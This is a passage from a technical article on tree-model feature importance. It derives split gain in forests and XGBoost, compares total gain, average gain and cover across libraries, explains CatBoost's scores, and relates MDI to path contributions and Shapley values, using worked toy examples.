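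They compared the rankings from the two kinds of score on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and counts mainly the top three features. The average overlap was between 0.69 and 0.84 on the two data sets with single decision trees, and between 0.05 and 0.43 on the three with boosted trees. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the single trees. For boosted models, though, a high Shapley value is weak evidence that a feature helps to guarantee the predicted class. They used shap's general-purpose methods instead of TreeSHAP, and for complex models they checked the guarantees only on a sample of inputs.

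## What gain measures, and why total and average gain can disagree

Path contributions and Shapley values explain one prediction at a time. Most tree libraries also give each feature a single score for the whole model, usually based on gain, the drop in impurity or training loss that a split produces. The training algorithm already computes the gain of every split it considers, so these scores require almost no extra computation and no further data.

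### Gain at one split

In a random forest, the gain of a split at node $t$ is

$$\text{gain}(t) = n_t\left[I(t) - \frac{n_L}{n_t}I(L) - \frac{n_R}{n_t}I(R)\right]$$

where $I$ is the impurity, $L$ and $R$ are the two children, and $n$ counts the training examples at each node. Dividing by the number of examples in the whole training set gives the gain per example. Documentation from NeuroData, for a tree library in the style of scikit-learn, uses this per-example version. For numerical labels, scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestRegressor* equates its squared-error criterion with variance reduction.

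The Fever split at the root of tree A lowers the average variance from 1,200 to 800, a gain of 400 per example. The Cough split among patients with a fever removes all of that node's variance of 1,600, but it affects only half the patients, so its gain averaged over all patients is 800 per example.

Boosted models train on many different losses, and variance suits only some of them. Chen and Guestrin therefore derive gain from the loss itself. For each example $i$, let $g_i$ be the first derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction and $h_i$ the second derivative. In other words, $g_i$ is the slope of the loss and $h_i$ is how fast that slope changes. Let $G$ and $H$ be their sums over the examples at a node. If the node becomes a leaf that adds $w$ to the prediction of each of its examples, the loss, including a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ on large leaf values, changes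 by approximately

$$Gw + \tfrac{1}{2}(H+\lambda)w^2$$

The best choice is $w = -G/(H+\lambda)$, which lowers the penalized loss by $\frac{1}{2}S$, where $S = G^2/(H+\lambda)$. A split replaces one leaf with two, and the training objective charges a fixed amount $\gamma$ for each leaf. The gain is what the two new leaves save, minus what the old one saved, minus the charge for the additional leaf:

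$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left[S_L + S_R - S\right] - \gamma$$

Here $S_L$ and $S_R$ are the values of $S$ at the left and right child. If the first part is smaller than $\gamma$, the gain is negative and the tree is better without the split. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* relates this to pruning.

### Why the two formulas agree for squared error

Without the penalties, and with $\frac{1}{2}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$ as the loss, XGBoost's gain is half the number of examples times the variance reduction. To see why, write $r_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$ for the residual. Then $g_i = -r_i$ and $h_i = 1$, so a node with $n$ examples and mean residual $\bar{r}$ has $G = -n\bar{r}$ and $H = n$. Its term in the formula is

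$$\frac{G^2}{H} = n\bar{r}^2 = \sum_i r_i^2 - n\,\mathrm{Var}$$

The last step uses the fact that $n$ times the variance equals the sum of squares minus $n\bar{r}^2$. The formula adds this term for both children and subtracts it for the parent. Every example at the parent is in exactly one child, so the sums of squares cancel, which leaves

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{2}\big[n\,\mathrm{Var} - n_L\mathrm{Var}_L - n_R\mathrm{Var}_R\big] = \frac{n}{2}\times\text{variance reduction}$$

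We can check this at tree A's root with four patients, one per leaf, whose labels are 0, 0, 0 and 80. If the model starts by predicting 20 for everyone, the residuals are −20, −20, −20 and 60, so $G = 0$ at the root. The two patients without a fever have $G = 40$ and the two with a fever have $G = -40$. Each child contributes $40^2/2 = 800$ to the bracket, so the gain is half of 1,600, or 800. The variance reduction is 400, and multiplying it by 4/2 also gives 800.

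Everyone has the same starting prediction, so the residuals in the first tree have the same variance as the labels. In later trees, the relevant variance is that of the residuals the earlier trees left.

### The number the software prints

XGBoost would print a gain of 1,600 for tree A's root instead of 800, because it leaves out the factor of one half. In the Stack Overflow question *how is xgboost quality calculated*, dataShrimp tried to reproduce a printed gain by hand for a model of mushroom data. The result was wrong because the calculation included the half and assumed that $\lambda$ was 0, when it was 1. XGBoost's list of parameters gives 1 as the default for $\lambda$. The algorithm in Chen and Guestrin's paper also scores splits without the half, and without subtracting $\gamma$.

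Leaving out the factor of one half doubles every gain, so it doesn't change the rankings. Leaving out $\gamma$ could change them slightly, because subtracting a fixed amount at every split would reduce total gain most for features with many splits. According to a question in the forum thread *Meaning of kRtEps*, the software uses $\gamma$ only when it prunes the tree.

$\lambda$ matters less in larger nodes. With the default of 1 and four patients, the printed gain at tree A's root falls from 1,600 to 1,067. With 4,000 patients in the same proportions, it falls by only 0.05%. The penalty matters more in classification because the second derivative is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This is at most 0.25, so $H$ is at most a quarter of the number of examples.

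Raw gains also depend on the units of the label. If a hospital records risk as a fraction instead of in points out of 100, and $\lambda$ is 0, the trees make the same splits but every gain is 10,000 times smaller. Raw gains from different models are therefore hard to compare, and shares of the total gain are safer.

### From splits to features

There are several ways to combine the gains of all the splits on a feature into one score. The source code in Chen, in *gbtree.h*, defines the options that XGBoost offers:

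- Total gain (`total_gain`) is the sum of the gains of all splits on the feature.
- Split count (`weight`) is the number of those splits, whatever their size.
- Average gain (`gain`) is total gain divided by split count.
- Total cover (`total_cover`) is the sum of $H$ over the nodes that split on the feature. Average cover (`cover`) divides this by the split count. With squared error, $H$ is the number of training examples at the node.

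The code returns scores only for features with at least one split, so a feature missing from the output has a score of 0.

The scores below for trees A and B are per training example and leave out the factor of one half, so they equal the variance reductions you would get from a forest.

| Tree | Feature | Gain of each split | Total gain | Average gain | Total cover | Average cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
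| A | Fever | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Cough | 0 and 800 | 800 | 400 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | Cough | 625 | 625 | 625 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Fever | 0 and 800 | 800 | 400 | 1 | 1/2 |

In tree B, Fever ranks first by total gain and Cough ranks first by average gain. Fever's two splits together remove more variance than Cough's single split, but one of Fever's splits removes none, which halves Fever's average. In tree A, Cough ranks first by total gain, and the two features tie on average gain.

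The table also shows how total gain violates consistency. Tree B relies on Cough more than tree A does, yet Cough's total gain falls from 800 to 625. Its average gain rises from 400 to 625, but only because tree A has a Cough split with no gain. Deleting the splits with no gain from both trees leaves every prediction the same. Each feature then has one split per tree, so its average gain equals its total gain, and both fall for Cough.

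The reversal in tree B therefore depends on counting a split that doesn't change the output. XGBoost would not make that split if its gain were exactly 0, because it requires a gain of more than about one millionth, as *Meaning of kRtEps* explains. But a very small difference between labels is enough. If the labels of the two patients without a cough were 0 and 0.01, the split between them would have a gain of 0.00005, 50 times the minimum.

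### What average gain rewards

Average gain favors features that the model uses rarely but at large nodes. A split that lowers the variance by 400 at a node with 10,000 examples has 100 times the gain of one that lowers it by 400 at a node with 100 examples. A feature used only once, near the root, therefore has a high average gain. Using it again in hundreds of small nodes further down would raise its total gain but lower its average.

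A yes/no feature can appear only once on a path, since all inputs past that split have the same value for it, while a feature like age can appear many times with different thresholds. MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python* warns that split counts can favor numerical features and features with many distinct values. Average gain divides total gain by the split count, so it tends to rank such features lower.

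A feature's average gain can fall when the model uses it more. Suppose a model splits on age once, with a gain of 1,000, and allowing deeper trees adds four more age splits with a gain of 50 each. The total gain rises from 1,000 to 1,200, but the average falls from 1,000 to 240.

In boosting, average gain also favors features that the model uses in early rounds, when the residuals are still large. In the boosted version of tree A, with a learning rate of 0.1, each round leaves 90% of every residual. Gain depends on squared residuals, so it falls to 81% of its previous value each round. The Fever split's gain is 400 per example in the first tree, about 60 in the tenth and 0.01 in the fiftieth. Over all 50 trees, Fever has a total gain of about 2,105 and an average gain of 42. A feature that appeared only in the first tree, with a gain of 100, would have more than twice Fever's average but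 less than a twentieth of its total.

These totals are larger than the training error that the model removed. Fever and Cough together have a total gain of about 6,316 per example, but the variance at the start was 1,200. Each split's gain is the reduction in error from adding the full leaf values, but the model adds only a tenth of each value. With squared error and no penalties, a step of size $\nu$ achieves a fraction $1-(1-\nu)^2$ of the gain. Here that fraction is 0.19, and 0.19 × 6,316 is about 1,200. As long as the learning rate is constant, this factor is the same for all splits and does not affect each feature's share of the total gain.

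Sometimes the choice between total and average gain changes the scores but not the order of the features. Vertica's *XGB_PREDICTOR_IMPORTANCE*, the manual page for a function in the database Vertica, shows both for a model that classifies iris flowers. Each column adds up to 100%:

| Feature | Share of splits | Total gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petal length | 36.9% | 60.7% | 51.3% |
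| Petal width | 26.2% | 35.9% | 42.8% |
| Sepal length | 15.4% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Sepal width | 21.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |

Petal length leads by 25 percentage points in total gain but by less than 9 in average gain, because the model splits on it most often. The sepal measurements account for more than a third of the splits but only about 3% of the total gain.

### Which score to use

Total gain is the better choice for the usual question of which features the training algorithm relied on most to reduce its error. A feature's share of total gain is easy to interpret as its part of all the gain in the model, and the shares add up to 100%. Total gain also hardly changes when a tree contains a few splits that achieve nothing.

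Average gain measures how much a typical split on a feature improves the fit. That could help someone who is writing a short list of rules by hand and needs each test to make a large difference. Few people look at an importance chart for that reason, so average gain is an odd default.

Split count is useful for maintenance. If a laboratory changes the units of a blood test, the test's split count is the number of thresholds that become wrong. Like a count of the splits on a path, it is a poor measure of influence.

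With squared error, total cover divided by the number of training examples is the average number of times an example's paths test the feature. In trees A and B this average is 1 for both features, since every patient goes through one Fever test and one Cough test. With the usual loss for classification, an example with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the cover and one with a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01, so cover mainly reflects examples the model was still uncertain about.

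### What each library reports

"Gain" means different things in different libraries, and even in different interfaces to the same library. In XGBoost's Python interface, it is the average over splits, according to the documentation quoted in Stack Abuse's *Get Feature Importance from XGBRegressor with XGBoost*. In R, the code in XGBoost's *R/xgb.importance.R* requests total gains and divides each feature's total by the sum of all the totals. The default importance measure in Python also depends on how the user trained the model. MLJAR notes that the scikit-learn-style interface defaults to gain, while `get_score` defaults to split count.

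Google Cloud's *The ML.FEATURE_IMPORTANCE function* documents average gain for boosted trees and random forests in BigQuery, Google's cloud database. Scikit-learn's forests use the total reduction in impurity, rescaled so that the scores sum to 1, according to a copy of its documentation on the OCaml website. In LightGBM, "gain" means total gain in both the Python plotting function and *lgb.importance* in R.

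| Interface | Default output | Meaning of "gain" |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn forests, `feature_importances_` | Total impurity reduction, scaled to sum to 1 | The same quantity, under the name "Gini importance" |
| XGBoost in Python, `feature_importances_` | Gain | Average per split |
| XGBoost in Python, `get_score` | Split count | Average per split |
| XGBoost in R, `xgb.importance` | Gain, cover and split count, sorted by gain | Share of total gain |
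| BigQuery, `ML.FEATURE_IMPORTANCE` | Gain, cover and split count | Average per split |
| LightGBM in Python, `plot_importance` | Split count, unless the model specifies gain | Total |
| LightGBM in R, `lgb.importance` | Gain, cover and split count | Total, as a percentage |
| CatBoost, `get_feature_importance` | Change in predictions, or change in loss for ranking | No measure of that name |

Two people can therefore examine the same XGBoost model and disagree about its most important feature. If tree B were an XGBoost model without penalties, the R interface would rank Fever first, with 56% of the gain to Cough's 44%. The Python interface would rank Cough first, with a gain of 625 per example to Fever's 400. Python users can get the R ranking by setting `importance_type` to `total_gain`, one of five options listed in XGBoost's *Python API Reference*.

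With more than two classes, the R function by default combines the trees for all classes, so a feature that matters for only one class may rank low. Its `trees` argument lets the user calculate the scores from one class's trees at a time, as XGBoost's *Feature importance* shows for the iris data.

### CatBoost's default measure

CatBoost's default does not use gain. It measures how much the predictions change when the result of a test changes. According to CatBoost's *Feature importance*, the method, PredictionValuesChange, compares pairs of leaves on opposite sides of a split on the feature. If the leaves have values $v_1$ and $v_2$ and contain $c_1$ and $c_2$ training examples, the pair adds

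$$\frac{c_1c_2}{c_1+c_2}(v_1-v_2)^2$$

to the feature's score. CatBoost then rescales the scores to sum to 100.

Trees A and B use the same feature at every node on a level, as CatBoost's trees do, so the method works on them. In tree A, having a fever raises the output from 0 to 80 for patients with a cough and makes no difference for the others. With a quarter of the examples in each leaf, Fever's score is 1/8 × 80² = 800. Cough's score is also 800, so each feature gets 50 after the scores are rescaled to sum to 100. In tree B, Fever again scores 800. Cough raises the output from 0 to 10 without a fever and from 0 to 90 with one, so it scores 1/8 × (10² + 90²) = 1,025. After rescaling, Cough gets 56.2 and Fever 43.8.

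These scores match how the two trees behave. The symptoms score equally in tree A, where they play the same role, and Cough ranks first in tree B, which adds points for a cough. The order of the tests has no effect here because the method compares only the leaves. However, the formula doesn't use the labels, so it measures only how strongly a feature moves the predictions. In a model that has fitted noise, a feature can move the predictions a lot without making them more accurate.

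For ranking models, such as those that order search results, the default is LossFunctionChange, which estimates how much worse the loss would be without the feature. Retraining the model without each feature would take too long, so CatBoost approximates this by removing the feature from the existing trees and averaging the leaves that its splits had separated. The score depends on the data set used to calculate it, and a negative score means the estimated loss was better without the feature.

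CatBoost can also create splits on combinations of features. It divides a combination's score equally among its members, so each feature in a combination of three gets a third. As with Shapley values, you then can't tell from a feature's score how much it contributed alone and how much in combination.

### Errors in papers and documentation

These conventions differ, so descriptions of them are often wrong. The Packt textbook section *Implementing XGBoost's feature importance* defines gain as the improvement in the model's accuracy, averaged over all trees. XGBoost measures the reduction in loss, which can fall without any change in accuracy, for example when the predicted probability for an ill patient rises from 0.6 to 0.8. It also averages over splits rather than trees. Averaging over all trees would divide every feature's total by the same number, so it would rank the features the same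 way as total gain.

ELI5's *LightGBM* page describes LightGBM's gain as an average, which contradicts LightGBM's documentation. Research papers often use "gain importance" for the total. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, define it as the sum of a feature's split gains. They treat it as another name for mean decrease in impurity (MDI), which is the total gain per training example, averaged over a forest's trees. Their formula keeps the factor of one half and divides by the number of examples, so tree A's root would get 200. They also prove that no split has a negative gain on the training data, so even a useless feature usually gets a positive score, whether the library reports the total or the average.

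Mistaking which kind of importance a library reports can affect a study's conclusions. *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making* (Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues, 2026) compares how stable feature rankings are when data are missing, using records of 568 patients examined for bladder cancer. It states that XGBoost and LightGBM report average gain per split and that CatBoost reports each feature's total reduction in loss. The description is right for XGBoost in Python but wrong for LightGBM, which reports total gain. For a classification task like this one, CatBoost's default importance measures the change in predictions, not the reduction in loss.

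They delete up to 30% of the values and measure stability partly by the average relative change in the top ten features' scores. In LightGBM, the score of the protein NSE, the top feature on complete data, fell from 390 to 309, 252 and then 153. A total can fall because the whole model has fewer or weaker splits, even if the feature's share stays the same. If they compared raw totals for LightGBM with rescaled scores for other methods, some of LightGBM's apparent instability would come from the choice of score. Not all of it would, because NSE also dropped from first place to fourth. Their other measure, the overlap between the top ten features, isn't affected by scale, but the top ten still depends on whether the library reports a total or an average.

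## How gain adds up the paths, and what it loses

Tree software calculates a feature's total gain from the nodes of the trees, without using any particular input's path. But every training example takes a path through those nodes, and the feature's gain can be rewritten as an average over these paths, using either path contributions or the change in impurity along each path. Both methods give the mean decrease in impurity (MDI), a forest's average total gain per training example.

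### Gain as an average of path contributions

For a single tree that uses variance as its impurity, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved that

$$\mathrm{MDI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_j(x_i)\, y_i$$

where $\phi_j(x_i)$ is the path contribution of feature $j$ for training example $i$, and $y_i$ is the example's label. To get a feature's MDI, you multiply its contribution by the label for each example and take the average.

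Both sides are sums over the splits on the feature, so it is enough to prove the identity for one split. Let the node have $n_t$ examples with mean label $\mu$, and let its children have $n_L$ and $n_R$ examples with means $\mu_L$ and $\mu_R$. When you subtract the children's variances from the parent's, the squared labels cancel, as they did in the derivation of XGBoost's gain. The gain of the split is therefore

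$$n_L\mu_L^2 + n_R\mu_R^2 - n_t\mu^2$$

Every example that goes left gets a contribution of $\mu_L - \mu$, and the labels of these examples add up to $n_L\mu_L$. The products of contribution and label at this node therefore add up to

$$(\mu_L-\mu)\,n_L\mu_L + (\mu_R-\mu)\,n_R\mu_R = n_L\mu_L^2 + n_R\mu_R^2 - \mu\,(n_L\mu_L+n_R\mu_R)$$

The last bracket is the sum of all the labels at the node, $n_t\mu$, so the two expressions are equal.

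In tree A, the calculation looks like this:

| Patient | Label | Fever's contribution | Cough's contribution | Fever × label | Cough × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cough only | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | +20 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Both symptoms | 80 | +20 | +40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Average | 20 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 800 |

The averages of 400 and 800 match the total gains of Fever and Cough. Only the last patient adds to these averages, because the other three labels are 0. Each feature's contributions average 0 over the training examples, so you could subtract 20 from every label without changing the result. The formula is therefore the covariance between a feature's contributions and the labels, and a feature has a high MDI if its contributions tend to be higher for examples with higher labels.

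In a single tree, MDI is also the average squared contribution. Fever's contributions are all 20 or −20, so their squares average 400. Cough's squares are 0, 0, 1,600 and 1,600, which average 800. For one split, the squared changes add up to the same expression as the gain. If a path tests the feature twice, the cross terms average 0, because all examples at the lower node share the earlier change and their later changes average 0. In a forest, the squaring happens within each tree before averaging, so a feature can have a high MDI even if its contributions to a particular prediction cancel between trees.

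*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) interprets MDI another way. A feature's MDI divided by the variance of the labels is the R² you get by predicting each label from the baseline plus that feature's contributions. In tree A, Cough's contributions give predictions of 20, 20, −20 and 60. Each is off by 20, so the mean squared error is 400 instead of the original 1,200, and the R² is two thirds.

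Knowing only whether a patient has a cough explains one third of the variance, since the best predictions are then 0 and 40. Cough's contributions account for two thirds because their size also depends on whether the patient has a fever.

The covariance formula also works for classification with the Gini index, which Li and colleagues show is equal to the sum of the variances of separate 0/1 labels for each class. In a boosted model with squared error and no penalties, residuals take the place of the labels in each tree. One weakness of MDI, easy to see in this formula, is that it evaluates the contributions on the same labels that determined them, so Li and colleagues propose using out-of-bag examples instead.

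### Gain as an average drop in uncertainty

The other identity comes from Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*. They define a local MDI, which follows an input's path and credits each drop in impurity to the feature tested there. If the path visits nodes $n_0, \dots, n_d$ and $I$ is the impurity, then

$$\text{local MDI}_j(x) = \sum_{k\,:\,n_{k-1}\text{ splits on } j} \left[I(n_{k-1}) - I(n_k)\right]$$

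For a forest, you average this over the trees. The code is the same as for path contributions, except that it uses impurities instead of node values.

The average over the training examples is again MDI, because a split's gain is the sum of the differences between the parent's impurity and that of the child each example goes to, taken over the examples that reach the split. This holds for any measure of impurity, including entropy.

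These are the scores in tree A:

| Patient | Output | Fever's local MDI | Cough's local MDI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Cough only | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Fever only | 0 | −400 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Both symptoms | 80 | −400 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Average | 20 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |

For the patient with both symptoms, Fever has a local MDI of −400 but a path contribution of +20. The path contribution measures the change in the expected score, which rises from 20 to 40 when we learn that the patient has a fever. Local MDI measures the reduction in variance. It is negative here because the patient moves from a group with labels 0, 0, 0 and 80 to a group with labels 0 and 80, which raises the variance from 1,200 to 1,600 and makes the score harder to predict. The Cough test then removes the remaining uncertainty.

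A negative local MDI doesn't mean that the split was a mistake. The same Fever test settles the prediction for everyone without a fever, and the gain counts both groups. Sutera and colleagues give a similar example for classification, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of examples in class $k$. If a quarter of patients are ill, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If a test result puts a patient in a group where half are ill, the entropy rises to 1 bit, and the feature gets a score of −0.19 for that patient.

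Local MDI is less useful for explaining why an output is high or low. The patient with only a fever and the patient with both symptoms have the same local MDI scores, although the model predicts 0 for the first and 80 for the second. Their path contributions for Cough differ, at −40 and +40. In classification, though, path contributions explain the probability of one chosen class, while local MDI covers the uncertainty about all the classes at once.

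### What the average leaves out

A feature's gain doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers predictions. Suppose you swap the two leaves for patients with a fever in tree A, so that a patient with only a fever gets 80 and a patient with both symptoms gets 0. Every split separates the same mix of labels as before, so the gains are still 400 and 800. But a cough now lowers the score of a patient with a fever by 80 points instead of raising it by 80.

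Gain also doesn't show which features interact. The two models below have equal gains, but a cough has the same effect on every patient in only one of them. As before, each kind of patient makes up a quarter of the data.

| Patient | Model with separate effects | Model with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 20 |
| Cough only | 50 | 30 |
| Fever only | 60 | 50 |
| Both symptoms | 110 | 120 |
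| Gain of Fever | 900 | 900 |
| Gain of Cough | 625 | 625 |

Both trees split on Fever first. In the first model, a cough always adds 50 points. In the second, it adds 10 points for a patient without a fever and 70 for a patient with one. A doctor deciding whether to worry about a cough in a patient without a fever would need to know which model it was, but couldn't work that out from the gains.

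The average also doesn't show how many inputs a feature affects. Suppose a genetic marker adds 100 points but only 1% of patients have it. If nothing else interacts with it, its gain is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 per patient. A symptom that half of all patients have and that adds 20 points has a gain of 0.5 × 0.5 × 20² = 100. The two would rank next to each other, although the marker is decisive for a few patients and the symptom matters a little for everyone.

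Lundberg and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in a model of the risk of death, trained on data from 9,932 people followed for up to 20 years in a health survey. High systolic blood pressure had a large effect on the prediction, but only for a minority of people. Very high values could raise the predicted risk considerably, while no value could lower it by nearly as much. They saw this by plotting each person's Shapley value as a dot, whereas a bar chart of importance would have shown a single bar for blood pressure.

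Gain also omits the thresholds. If patients' ages are spread evenly between 20 and 80, a 40-point jump in risk at age 30 has a gain of about 222 per patient, and so does the same jump at age 70. The splits, or a plot of the predictions against age, show where the risk changes.

Calculating importance separately for different groups can recover some of what was lost, but not always. *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example, restated here in medical terms. A blood marker determines the diagnosis for women at one clinic and for men at another, and is useless for all other patients. Each clinic treats equal numbers of men and women, so the marker provides half a bit of information on average at both. Comparing the two averages would suggest that the marker works the same way at both clinics.

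They solve this by making the comparison at every split on the marker. They calculate how much information the split provides for all the examples at the node and for only those from one clinic, then add up the absolute differences across the forest. The differences are large below a split on sex, and they can't cancel because they are absolute.

### When gain divides credit fairly

Under certain conditions, there is a precise sense in which MDI is fair. Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, worked out what it converges to if

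- the features and the target are categorical, and impurity is entropy;
- each split creates one branch for every value of the feature;
- each node splits on a feature drawn at random from those not yet used on the path, until none are left;
- there are infinitely many trees and unlimited training data.

The result uses mutual information, $I(Y;S)$, which is the drop in the entropy of the target $Y$ when you learn the features in the set $S$. If you already know the features in $B$, the further drop from learning feature $X_j$ is $I(Y;X_j \mid B)$. With $p$ features, the theorem says that

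$$\mathrm{MDI}_j = \sum_{B \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|B|!\,(p-|B|-1)!}{p!}\; I(Y;X_j \mid B)$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. When a tree splits on $X_j$, the features in $B$ are the ones it has already tested on that path. Because it chose them at random, averaging over the trees amounts to averaging over every order in which one could learn the features.

Sutera and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the weights are those of the Shapley value, so MDI under these conditions is the Shapley value of a game in which $v(S) = I(Y;S)$. The features' scores therefore add up to the information they jointly provide about the target, and two features that are equally informative in every combination get equal scores. Louppe and colleagues also proved that a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning it provides no information about the target in any combination with other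 features. Adding irrelevant features doesn't change the other scores.

If the output is the exclusive-or of Fever and Cough, a tree that tests Fever first gives Fever no gain and Cough one full bit. When splits are chosen at random, half the trees test Cough first and give the full bit to Fever instead, so each symptom averages half a bit.

The theorem has a version for variance, where $v(S)$ is the variance that the features in $S$ explain. For tree A's data, this is 400 for either symptom alone and 1,200 for both. Random trees would therefore give each symptom ½ × 400 + ½ × 800 = 600, instead of 400 for Fever and 800 for Cough. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) extends the results to any impurity measure whose splits never have negative gain, but warns that a relevant feature may then score 0. With variance, for example, a feature would score 0 if it affected only how widely the labels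 vary and never their average.

In these theorems, with unlimited data and random splits, MDI credits features for their information about the labels, not for their influence on a model's output. This helps identify which measurements are related to a disease, but it doesn't show how a particular trained model uses them.

### What changes when splits are greedy

Real forests have limited data, and their splits usually have two branches. They also split each node on the best of several candidate features instead of a random one. Strong features therefore collect near the root and weaker ones near the leaves, so many of the terms in the formula never occur in any tree, an effect Louppe and colleagues call masking.

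They measured the effect on the seven-segment displays of digital clocks, where the task is to recognize a digit from which segments are lit. They grew 10,000 trees for each setting and found that the scores with random splits closely matched the theory. These are the theoretical scores in bits, next to the scores when every node chose the best of all seven segments:

| Segment | Random splits | Best of seven |
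|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 0.656 | 0.835 |
| Upper left | 0.581 | 0.799 |
| Middle | 0.542 | 0.412 |
| Upper right | 0.531 | 0.475 |
| Top | 0.412 | 0.306 |
| Bottom | 0.372 | 0.372 |
| Lower right | 0.225 | 0.120 |

The two left-hand segments each divide the ten digits into groups of six and four, a more even split than any other segment gives. Greedy trees therefore always start with one of them, and never measure how informative the others are on their own. The total stays at 3.32 bits, but more of it goes to the left-hand segments and less to most of the others. The order also changes, with upper right overtaking middle and bottom overtaking top.

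Greedy splitting also costs MDI its consistency. As the previous section showed, Cough's total gain falls from 800 to 625 between tree A and tree B, although tree B relies on coughs more, and so does its average gain once you prune the splits that achieve nothing. The gains for both orders of splitting show why:

| Order of splits | Tree A's data: Fever | Tree A's data: Cough | Tree B's data: Fever | Tree B's data: Cough |
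|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 400 | 800 | 400 | 1,025 |
| Cough first | 800 | 400 | 800 | 625 |
| Average | 600 | 600 | 600 | 825 |

Whichever symptom is tested first, Cough's gain is 225 higher on tree B's data than on tree A's, so its average over the two orders is also 225 higher. But greedy training produces only one order for each tree. Tree A tests Fever first, which gives Cough a gain of 800, and tree B tests Cough first, which gives it 625. Because Cough became the stronger feature, it moved to the root, where it no longer gets credit for the combination of the two symptoms.

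The same problem occurs when impurity is measured by entropy instead of variance. Sutera and colleagues describe two classification tasks with the same two features. The first feature provides more information about the first target than about the second, both on its own (0.091 bits against 0.002) and once the other feature is known (0.269 against 0.243). Yet its MDI in a greedy tree is 0.091 for the first target and 0.243 for the second, because it is at the root of the first tree and on the second level of the second.

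Part of the theorem still holds with greedy splitting. With fully grown trees and unlimited data, the scores add up to the total information, and irrelevant features get 0. But a score of 0 no longer proves that a feature is irrelevant, since better features may have masked it. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that MDI doesn't estimate any single property of the population. It can reflect a feature's relation to the target on its own, its relation given other features, and details of the tree-building algorithm.

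Even so, growing random trees to get fairer scores is usually a bad idea. Each split divides the data, so trees that split on useless features soon have too few examples left to measure the useful ones. Louppe and colleagues therefore consider greedy splitting a sound strategy when data are limited, even though it may bias the scores. One can also defend the 625 as a correct description of training, because the Cough split in tree B did reduce the variance by that much, but it doesn't measure how much the finished model depends on coughs.

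For that purpose, Lundberg and colleagues suggest averaging the absolute Shapley values of the predictions. This gives Fever and Cough 20 points each in tree A, and 20 and 25 points in tree B, so the extra weight on coughs raises only Cough's score. The method needs more computation than gain, and taking absolute values still discards the direction of each effect.

### How close local MDI comes to Shapley values in practice

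Sutera and colleagues tested how much the choice between these local scores matters. They trained forests of 1,000 trees with random splits on six classification data sets and calculated three sets of scores for each input: local MDI, path contributions, and Shapley values from TreeSHAP. The last two explained the probability of the predicted class. For each input, they then measured how strongly the features' scores under one method correlated with their scores under another. The results for local MDI and TreeSHAP were:

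| Data set | Features | Average correlation | Average rank correlation | Inputs with correlation of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock digits, all ten | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Clock digits, 200 random draws | 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 88% |
| Wine | 13 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 79% |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 38% |

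Local MDI agreed with path contributions about as well, with average correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. The methods therefore pick out much the same features for most inputs, but for roughly 1% to 10% of inputs, depending on the data set, the scores hardly correlated. Sutera and colleagues suspect this happens because local MDI covers all the classes while the other two methods cover only the predicted one, but they didn't test this.

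The agreement is not very surprising, because most paths in these forests end in a leaf where nearly all the examples belong to one class. On such a path, a test that makes the predicted class more likely usually reduces the uncertainty too. With numerical labels, the two can easily diverge, as they do for Fever in tree A. Random splits are also the setting in which local MDI and path contributions should, in theory, behave like Shapley values.

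They therefore repeated the comparison on the clock digits and the handwritten digits with increasingly greedy splits. The correlation stayed close to 1 on average but varied more between inputs. They used the absolute values of the scores for this test, so it ignored any disagreement about whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

They also compared global scores on the clock digits, including SAGE, which estimates Shapley values for how much each feature reduces a model's loss. SAGE and MDI gave nearly the same scores with random splits. With greedy splits, SAGE, MDI and the average absolute values from TreeSHAP all shifted credit towards the two left-hand segments. Shapley values average over the orders in which features could be revealed to a finished model, but they can't undo the choices made during training.

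## Why features that carry no information still receive gain

With real data, a feature that has nothing to do with the label, such as a random number assigned to each patient, almost always gets some gain and can rank above features that matter. Its gain would be 0 if the data were unlimited.

Features that carry no information still receive gain for two reasons. First, no split has a negative gain on the training examples, because each child gets the value that best fits its own examples. Second, the algorithm tries many splits and keeps the best one, but it measures the gain on the same examples it used to choose the split. A feature with many possible thresholds has more chances to fit the noise.

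### A coin flip and a random number

This example uses tree A's data with one patient per leaf, so the labels are 0, 0, 0 and 80 and their variance is 1,200. Each patient also has two useless features, a coin flip that came up heads for two patients and tails for the other two, and a random number between 0 and 1.

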